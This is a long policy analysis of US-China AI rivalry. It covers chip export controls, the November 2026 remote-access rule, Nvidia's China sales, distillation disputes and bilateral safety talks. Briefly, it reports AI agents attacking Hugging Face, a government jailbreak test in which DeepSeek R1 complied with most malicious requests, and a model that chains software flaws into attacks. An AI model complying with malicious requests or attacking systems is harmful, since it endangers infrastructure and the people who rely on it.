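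The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) tightened the rules for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry must presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless it has reason to think otherwise, such as an approved designer. The same month, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into tiers of access to chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

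The US has since both tightened and loosened its export controls. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies, but after Trump and Xi agreed to a truce, it suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). In January 2026 BIS moved exports of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review. The conditions include a cap on shipments at half of the product's American sales (Federal Register, 2026).

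### The rule of 16 November 2026

Until that November, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent one. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as a top customer of several American cloud providers. He estimated that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for his bill to close this gap, but the Senate did not pass it.

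BIS issued its rule anyway, and it took effect on 19 November. It covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that the supplier knows will give such companies more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts this at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which implies some 36,000 points per chip, over seven times the A100's score. The largest American data centres hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, so the limit applies even to fairly small clusters.

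| Situation | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A foreign data centre gives covered companies more than 12 million points | Suppliers of its chips need a licence, wherever it is |
| Covered companies use the power only to rank or recommend products or content | Exempt, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS |
| Covered companies rent chips inside the United States | Outside the rule |
| A supplier ships advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, whatever the use |
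| The recipient in one of those five countries is American or has an American parent | No country licence if the supplier reports monthly, but the data-centre provision still applies |
| A foreign data centre already gives covered companies large amounts of power | It needs a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue |

*China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts chips rented in America, where the authorities can more easily see who is using them. The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a Malaysian data centre takes on a large Chinese customer next year, BIS will treat the change of use as a new transfer, even if another company imported the hardware. The requirement also covers middlemen, such as a Singaporean company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese client, according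 to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Officials will judge data-centre applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban.

US export controls will also affect some friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that lack BIS approval, because they cannot qualify for the "authorized" status open to designers from Taiwan and many allied countries.

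The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules, and it had lobbied for Lawler's bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) makes both points and notes that BIS attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, a sign of a split within the government. A scandal also influenced the rule's timing. Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, said the controversy drove the rule. Huang has since returned to his post at Trump's request, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, citing Reuters.

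### From less compute to a longer lead

OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, by Belfield's figures, and nobody has found a way to reach the frontier with little compute. Chan, testifying to the House committee on China in April 2026, said that Chinese models trailed American ones by several months or more, and that their developers lacked both chips and money. Export controls limit only the supply of chips. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

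In an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes, Amodei wrote that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI probably falls within those years. If he is right, the controls don't have to hold China back forever, but China will have had time to build its own supply if powerful AI arrives later than he expects.

Critics reply that scarce compute makes Chinese engineers more inventive. Anthropic answers that better methods come from experiments, which also use compute, and that this will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. The answer is plausible, but the company's wider account is hard to test. In May 2026 it estimated the American lead at several months or more, and said the lead would be longer without smuggling, foreign compute rentals and distillation. This account fits either outcome, since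 Anthropic can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame leaks if they keep up. The November rule offers a better test than most because it targets one of the supposed leaks.

Anthropic thinks that closing the leaks could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier AI by 2028. But according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models and spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI first, and a frontier lead would not determine which country does better at either.

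### What a lead would deny China's army

Anthropic believes that a government that controls a new model can deploy the model's military abilities within weeks. The company's main example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which finds flaws in software and combines them into attacks. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

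Amodei has also argued, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO urges US to block AI chip sales to China*, that two equally powerful AI states would be less stable than two nuclear ones because each might believe it could win a war. Rendall and colleagues start from the same uncertainty about who would win and conclude that racing is dangerous. They and Amodei disagree about whether one country can get clearly ahead without frightening the other into acting first.

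Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the value of a lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and logistics also matter. The military argument is strongest for hacking, where the software is the weapon and a few months can decide who finds a flaw first. It is weaker for a war at sea, which also takes ships and missiles. An army needs far fewer chips to run a model than a developer needs to train one, so chip controls can delay a new ability in China much better than they can take away one it already has.

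### Whether a lead buys safety

Amodei said at Davos that American companies could not slow down because adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, but by September he wanted them to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study. Models now show that behaviour, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Controls on China are meant to let American companies take that time without losing their lead. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) quotes him as writing that, with the right measures, the American lead would widen significantly over the next three to five years.

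The size of America's lead limits how long its developers could pause without falling behind. If Chinese developers reach each level of ability L months after the Americans, and the Americans pause for d months while the Chinese do not, the lead shrinks to L − d months. A one-year pause would leave America 6 months behind if it started with a 6-month lead, but still 6 months ahead if it started with an 18-month lead. A two-year pause would use up even the longest lead that Anthropic hopes for. A year of the lead used for safety would also mean a year less of military advantage. The lead would shrink by less than d months if Chinese developers depend on copying, because they would have less to copy during the pause.

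Anthropic provided one good example of a company using a lead for safety in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was finding serious flaws by May, so how long such a lead lasts depends on American competitors as well as Chinese ones.

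Opponents fear that Americans will use a longer lead to go faster. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". A lead over China also does not make OpenAI and Anthropic wait for each other. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and inducing others to do the same.

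Amodei replies that American companies need rules at home as well as a lead over China. He wants outside evaluators working permanently inside each company, common limits among developers in democracies, and laws that restrict how fast AI may improve itself. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the plan, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators. The plan meets the objection only if the rules are adopted and bind everyone, and in November 2026 Amodei was still presenting his proposed legislation as an early outline. Without such rules, competition would probably lead companies to use the extra months to develop AI faster. The lead is necessary only if China would refuse to slow down too, and talks could help show whether it would.

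Anthropic also argues that the leading developers should be the more careful ones. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. In tests by a US government centre that used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These results suggest weaker protection against misuse, but they are not evidence that Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of a model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American.

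### Leverage, and the fear of stalling

Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects those talks to achieve more if America has a large advantage. A rival that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept limits. Export controls could also become a bargaining tool. Under Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to regulate.

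Amodei's version offers no such reward, since he wants the United States to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". The only pressure on China would then be its fear of falling further behind. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Sputnik quotes, thinks it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen the gap. The history of nuclear arms control partly supports him. In 1946, when only America had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The superpowers first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, once the Soviets had roughly caught up.

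People who distrust talks also worry that China could use them to stall. If a lead matters most over the next few years, delay would greatly help the side that is behind, and China may get it without asking because American officials don't want to spoil a summit. In November 2026 Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The trade truce gives Washington another reason to hold back. But these delays protected trade and the wider relationship, not talks on AI safety. BIS also released its remote-access rule three days before Trump met Xi, so a summit does not always stop a new control.

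### Distillation and theft

Distillation threatens the whole strategy because copying an ability takes less compute than discovering it. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) points out that the method is fairly common in the industry. American companies object to others distilling their models on a large scale and in breach of their terms of service. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this.

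The dispute escalated in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked above most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had distilled American models to build it. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China rejects the accusations. The share of K3's ability that came from copying matters for policy, because chip controls alone cannot stop a company from collecting a chatbot's answers. Anthropic argues that the controls would still help, since training a model on those answers also takes substantial compute.

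Anyone who stole a model's weights could use the model without having to train it. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels set by the research organisation RAND, so none could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone a capable state. Amodei's September programme therefore combined chip controls with stronger protection against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He opposes a ban on open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and wants mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models.

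### Wider forms of decoupling

A bill introduced in January 2025 by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would go much further. The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China. It would also bar Americans from investing in Chinese AI and from doing AI research with Chinese universities or companies. Taken literally, the import ban could make it a crime to download a Chinese open-weight model. Congress has not passed the bill.

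The government has adopted narrower limits on investment. A Treasury rule of October 2024 requires Americans to report certain investments in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and lets the Treasury undo prohibited deals. Capacity Media's *US Treasury Department restricts US investments in Chinese AI, chips* reports that Paul Rosen, the official in charge, was as concerned about the managerial help and contacts that come with American money as about the money itself.

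Washington is also trying to reduce its own dependence on China. *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a proposed rule that, starting in December 2027, would ban the government from buying products containing certain Chinese chips. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a hawkish think tank, supports the idea because it believes China seeks to dominate the market for the ordinary chips that federal agencies rely on. This worry is about supply and sabotage and has little to do with who builds the best AI.

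In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves, suspending foreign access to the two most advanced models from Anthropic, a company that had campaigned for controls on chips. The suspension, which lasted until 1 July, affected far more people than a ban on Chinese users would have.

### China's own version

Chinese leaders describe their policy as self-reliance, and it predates the American chip controls. The state's main chip investment fund dates from 2014 and the Made in China 2025 plan from 2015. The policy became more urgent in 2018, when an American ban on selling parts to the telecoms company ZTE nearly put it out of business. At a Politburo session on AI in April 2025, Xi called for hardware and software that China could develop and control by itself.

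China seeks leverage over other countries as well as self-reliance. In a speech in April 2020 Xi said that China should make other countries' supply chains more dependent on it to deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies. Its export controls on minerals are the clearest example. In 2023 China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, and in December 2024 it banned sales of both metals and of antimony to the United States. In October 2025 it announced that it would require licences for some foreign-made goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, closely imitating the American foreign direct product rule. It suspended both the ban and the new licence requirement after Xi and Trump met later that month. The ban's suspension was to end on 27 November 2026, and the ban would then resume unless Beijing extended the suspension.

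Chinese officials present all this as a defence against American coercion. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that after the November rule the foreign ministry spoke of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of American law to other countries' companies. But China's own rules increasingly apply abroad too. Since April 2026 China has issued six decrees on how companies with operations in China must behave inside and outside the country.

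On 30 November the US government warned American companies that the decrees exposed them to prosecution, seizure of assets, and bans on entering or leaving China, and that some of these risks extended to executives' families. A senior State Department official said the decrees affected where companies buy supplies, where they build factories, and how they obey their own countries' laws. A company could therefore be punished in China for complying with American controls. A former Trump official told Reuters that the warning was meant to give Washington leverage against China's hold on critical minerals, and found it unusual that neither the Treasury nor the Commerce Department had joined it.

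## Positions that combine talks, trade and restrictions

Most governments keep some technology ties with China and cut others. President Trump has supported two competing versions of this approach. Treasury Secretary Bessent wants to withhold the best chips from China while discussing the risks of AI with it. Nvidia, often with the Commerce Department's support, wants to sell China somewhat older chips so that Chinese developers keep relying on American technology.

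### Restricting technology while talking about risk

Bessent has taken the same position all year. In February 2026 he told a conference in São Paulo that the United States did not want to decouple from China but needed to de-risk, according to Business Recorder's *Bessent says US, China could have very productive relationship* (2026). In practice, this policy varies by type of good. The two governments are negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of ordinary imports in each direction, mostly consumer goods on the American side. Bessent wants some strategic production to move back to America or to nearby, trusted countries, as IANS's *US must de-risk China trade* (2026) reports. He wants to keep the most advanced chips out of China.

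The best argument for adding talks to this policy is that some agreements don't depend on who is ahead. In an interview after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent gave the example of an understanding that a human should take part in any major military decision, and said it had "nothing to do with competition." AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) summarises the interview, in which he also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

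Bessent also said in May that the United States could discuss AI safety with China because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). By that reasoning, if Chinese models caught up, Washington would have a reason to stop talking just when an accident with a Chinese system could do the most damage.

### A modest exchange between experts

In their Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a version of the talks that would require little of either side. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce the dangers they find. They would start with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as faulty code that could cripple critical infrastructure. They would also discuss how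 to make models do what users intend and stay inside safe environments.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose "parallel" action, an idea they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each government adopts a safeguard because it thinks the safeguard wise, whatever its rival does. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Diplomats negotiated when and how to announce it, but neither country made its own restraint conditional on the other's.

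They would keep three subjects out of the talks:

- Export controls. Washington could tighten or loosen them, but in a separate forum.
- Open-weight models. The experts could discuss how to secure them, but American pressure on China to stop releasing them would look like an attempt to hold China back. It would also contradict American policy, which encourages open models at home.
- Chinese access to the best American models. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in America.

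Under these limits, China could not use the meetings to ask for chips, and the United States could not use them to make Chinese models less capable.

McGuire favours safety agreements that would probably constrain AI development in China and, to a modest extent, in America. Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled hacking and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think such steps require trust that the two countries have not yet built.

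Their caution makes the talks easier to start but limits what the talks can achieve. An exchange without commitments would not stop the two countries from racing in the low-risk game described earlier, though shared test results could make both governments more careful.

### Whether Beijing will cooperate under restrictions

The main objection to combining restrictions with talks is that China may see the combination as one-sided. In September, after Amodei called for both in an essay, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what safety cooperation would even look like if Washington also restricts China's access to advanced compute. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook".

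Lee's question has a practical side because safety research also uses compute, so a country short of chips gives up more when it devotes some to testing. American speeches about preserving the lead also give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that a proposed safeguard is meant to slow China down.

Some writers argue that talks and restrictions can proceed separately. McGuire, who wants tighter controls, says that even an escalation would not "preclude" cooperation on AI safety, and MacCarthy and Schonander agree. China's conduct in 2026 partly supports this view. The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026) reports that on 9 September China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for distillation, and offered talks on AI in the same statement. The first session of the AI dialogue took place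 later that month. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, afterwards warned Washington against an "iron curtain" around AI but also called the technology a new frontier for cooperation.

So Beijing has not made the end of chip controls a condition for meeting. But it gives up little by attending a meeting. A Chinese delegation that included engineers and shared unflattering test results while the controls were tightening would be much stronger evidence for McGuire's view.

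Talks on AI are hard to separate from the dispute over chip exports. In September, the US and China discussed AI during wider consultations on trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Washington has also used chip sales as a bargaining tool before. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip were linked to a deal on rare-earth magnets, as Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025) reports. After that deal, Chinese negotiators have little reason to believe that export controls are not negotiable.

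### Selling older chips to keep China dependent

Nvidia argues that America gains more by supplying Chinese developers than by cutting them off. In October 2025 Jensen Huang said that about half the world's AI researchers were in China and that it would be a mistake for them not to build on American technology, according to Fortune (2025).

The argument depends on software as well as chips. Programmers use Nvidia's CUDA software to write code for its processors, and moving that code to another company's chips takes work and can introduce bugs. Developers who start with Nvidia therefore tend to stay, and the open-source AI they publish works well on American hardware. If Chinese developers cannot buy from Nvidia, they will write for Chinese chips, and Huawei will have a large home market to itself.

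Huang mainly fears a split in which open-source AI runs only on foreign technology and closed models run on American technology. He called that "a horrible outcome for the United States" in an interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang nearly lost his composure when pressed*. By May 2026 he was saying that Huawei was flourishing in Nvidia's absence and had begun exporting, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (2026).

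Nvidia also has a lot of money at stake. It held about 95% of China's advanced chip market before the controls tightened, and Huang had estimated that China's AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026. But some American officials have made the same argument. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to stay one step ahead of what China could build, while selling China enough that its developers "get addicted" to American technology (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). David Sacks, then at the White House, wanted to take market share from Huawei.

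Dependence would also preserve American leverage, because a threat to stop selling chips would not work on a country that makes all its own. But carrying out the threat, or even making it often, encourages the customer to find another supplier.

### The H20, the H200 and Blackwell

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the Biden administration's export limits. It was not one of the company's best chips, but it was good at inference, which means running a trained model. The Trump administration blocked sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying of Trump by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences.

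In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if it scores below 21,000 points of processing performance and moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from its memory. The score limit is more than four times the A100's score, and the original 2022 rules barred the A100. Exporters must show that sales to China won't delay American orders, buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.

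The testing requirement also helps the government collect money. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, and Trump imposed a 25% duty on such imports. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) concludes that the duty would presumably apply to chips bound for China.

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). An H200 scores roughly 15,800 points, so one full order comes to about 1.2 billion. This is a hundred times the November rule's threshold for foreign data centres, so even "older" chips can be very useful in such numbers.

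Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

The administration never approved sales of Blackwell, the more advanced generation that followed Hopper. But two days later Trump said that he would allow them "in two years or three years", once Nvidia had something better, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. Bessent had suggested something similar a year earlier. Congress may decide before then. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, have got their AI Overwatch Act into the final negotiations on the annual defence bill. The act would block Blackwell sales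 for at least 18 months. On 20 November, Trump said he wanted China to get only older chips and wouldn't mind if it got none, according to AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026).

Trump's approach ties the chips China may buy to Nvidia's progress, so each new American chip would eventually let China buy a better one. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed tying sales to China's progress instead. American companies could sell China chips that are at most marginally better than the best it makes in commercial quantities, and China's total computing power could not exceed 10% of America's. This would keep China somewhat dependent on American chips while limiting what it could do with them. The overall cap would be hard to enforce, though, because officials would need to know how many chips China makes, smuggles and rents.

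### Whether China would stay dependent

Critics of Nvidia's position reply that China will buy American chips while it needs them and replace them as soon as it can. China's policy of self-reliance is older than the chip controls, and its government can overrule companies that would prefer to keep buying. Lutnick's remark about addiction gave officials another reason to overrule them. The word is offensive in China, where people remember that Britain forced the country to accept opium, and Beijing responded by telling technology companies to halt H20 orders, according to OODA Loop's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*.

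Bessent drew the opposite conclusion from China's discouragement of the H20. According to Trend's Slovak report *USA by mohli získať peniaze z viacerých kategórií exportu*, he thought it showed that Beijing feared Nvidia's chips would become the Chinese standard. He may well be right, but a government that fears dependence will try to prevent it. Nvidia's supporters can reply that the controls caused much of that fear, and that Huawei would have found fewer customers if Washington had never cut off supplies. Events since 2022 cannot settle this, because China's own policy and the American controls both pushed Chinese buyers toward domestic chips.

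Timing also favours the critics, because China can use a chip as soon as it arrives, while America benefits from China's dependence only if it lasts. In a July 2025 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group of national security professionals warned Lutnick that the H20 was a "potent accelerator" of China's most advanced AI. If powerful AI is only a few years away, as Amodei expects, those years matter more than Nvidia's market share in the 2030s. Nvidia's argument is stronger if powerful AI takes longer to arrive.

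### The dispute between Treasury and Commerce

Bessent made the disagreement public on 13 November 2026, when he complained about Megaspeed. He said that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to blacklist the company. But Commerce "has the pen", he told CNBC, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Megaspeed, which had reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's chips, denies breaking the law. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

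Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row* reports that Trump explained the quarrel by saying one of the two men wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blow-up". Trump had defended Lutnick's delay, so he presumably saw Bessent as the hostile one. Neither label fits Bessent well, because he wants fewer chips to reach China but is also the administration's main advocate of the AI dialogue and wants more discussion of risk.

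Even Bessent has not described the limit consistently. On 13 November he said Trump had ruled out anything above the H100, Nvidia's earlier Hopper chip. A week later he said China could buy the H200, which has more and faster memory, and played down his differences with Lutnick.

### What each combination predicts

Supporters of combining restrictions with talks predict that chip controls will preserve the American lead and that China will do useful work on safety despite the controls. Supporters of chip sales to China predict that Chinese developers will stay with Nvidia even when they have a choice, and that the chips they buy will not cause America to lose its lead.

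| Development | If restrictions with talks work | If chip sales work |
|---|---|---|
| Washington tightens controls | Chinese models fall further behind, while Chinese experts keep sharing test methods | Huawei gains customers at home and abroad, while Chinese models keep pace |
| Washington loosens controls | Chinese models catch up faster, with little gain in safety cooperation | Chinese developers buy Nvidia's chips and write more software for them |
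| Chinese chips become good enough for most uses | The controls lose much of their force | Most developers still choose Nvidia because switching is costly |

Weak Chinese orders for the H200 would fit either view. They could mean that dependence on US chips was never achievable, or that earlier controls had already driven customers away. A better test would be what Chinese companies choose when both governments let them buy freely and Huawei offers a comparable chip, but neither condition held in late 2026.

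## What official talks have produced, and whether they steadied relations

American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at five meetings between November 2023 and November 2026, and officials discussed it separately in Geneva and New York. After three of the presidents' meetings, both governments published matching commitments on AI. They agreed in 2023 to hold talks, affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and agreed in September 2026 on a dialogue and an incident channel. The other results were reported by only one government or come from what officials told reporters.

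### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

At their November 2023 summit near San Francisco, Biden and Xi agreed that government experts should meet to address the risks of advanced AI, according to the White House (2024). In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Jake Sullivan recalls that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed to believe in private that the technology required some cooperation, but that they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

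The experts met on 14 May 2024. The Japan Times (2024) reported that they talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, with roughly nine officials on each side. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The American statement mentions nobody from either country's armed forces.

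The meeting produced no joint text, and each government published its own complaint. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and that the Chinese had rebuked Washington for "restrictions and pressure". Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls.

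American officials disagree about why. Sullivan thinks the Chinese were mostly sincere, because their companies were applying AI in industry rather than trying to build AGI. He also says Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in the room, doubts that the Chinese were either uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. Evidence of danger should change China's position if Sullivan is right, but if Remler is right, China might have been holding out for concessions.

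China has changed its position since then, although Washington still refuses to sell it the most advanced chips. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee revised the country's AI safety framework to cover loss of control, and Xi has since spoken repeatedly of keeping AI under human control. This fits Sullivan's reading slightly better, but public statements are easy to make, and Washington has also allowed some sales of less advanced chips.

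Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) calls this their first substantive joint statement on the dangers of AI to national security. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it is narrower than the agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control that the Los Angeles Times describes. A government could use AI to sort satellite warnings or recommend targets and still comply, as long as a person decided whether to fire.

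Sullivan advised Trump's incoming officials to continue the dialogue, but they showed little interest. The Geneva talks never had a second round.

### Beijing and Washington in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model revived the talks because its hacking ability alarmed both governments. American and Chinese officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted to start talks about such a channel but had not decided how formal it should be. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI.

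China listed an AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the Beijing summit, but the US government had still not published a matching statement that summer, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

On 20 September, officials met in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side with Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, China Daily reported. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that they discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warning of threats. The Geneva talks had been between diplomats and technology officials, but the New York talks were between trade negotiators, who had better access to their presidents and were also bargaining over tariffs and minerals.

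After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both lists, which are nearly identical. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the full Chinese list.

| | American text | Chinese text |
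|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
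| Rare earths | Both sides are working on American concerns about shortages | Not mentioned |

The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry did not confirm this and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference in names would matter only if the two governments meant different systems, for example if a Chinese official took "SI incident" to mean something more dramatic than an ordinary agent breaking into a website.

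The gaps in the two texts matter more. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek summary of the White House version, notes that this version sets no start date for the channel and doesn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose. The Chinese text is no more specific, so both governments had promised a channel for "incidents" without defining the word.

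The United States and China also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthroughs but valued the new working groups, which might keep disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

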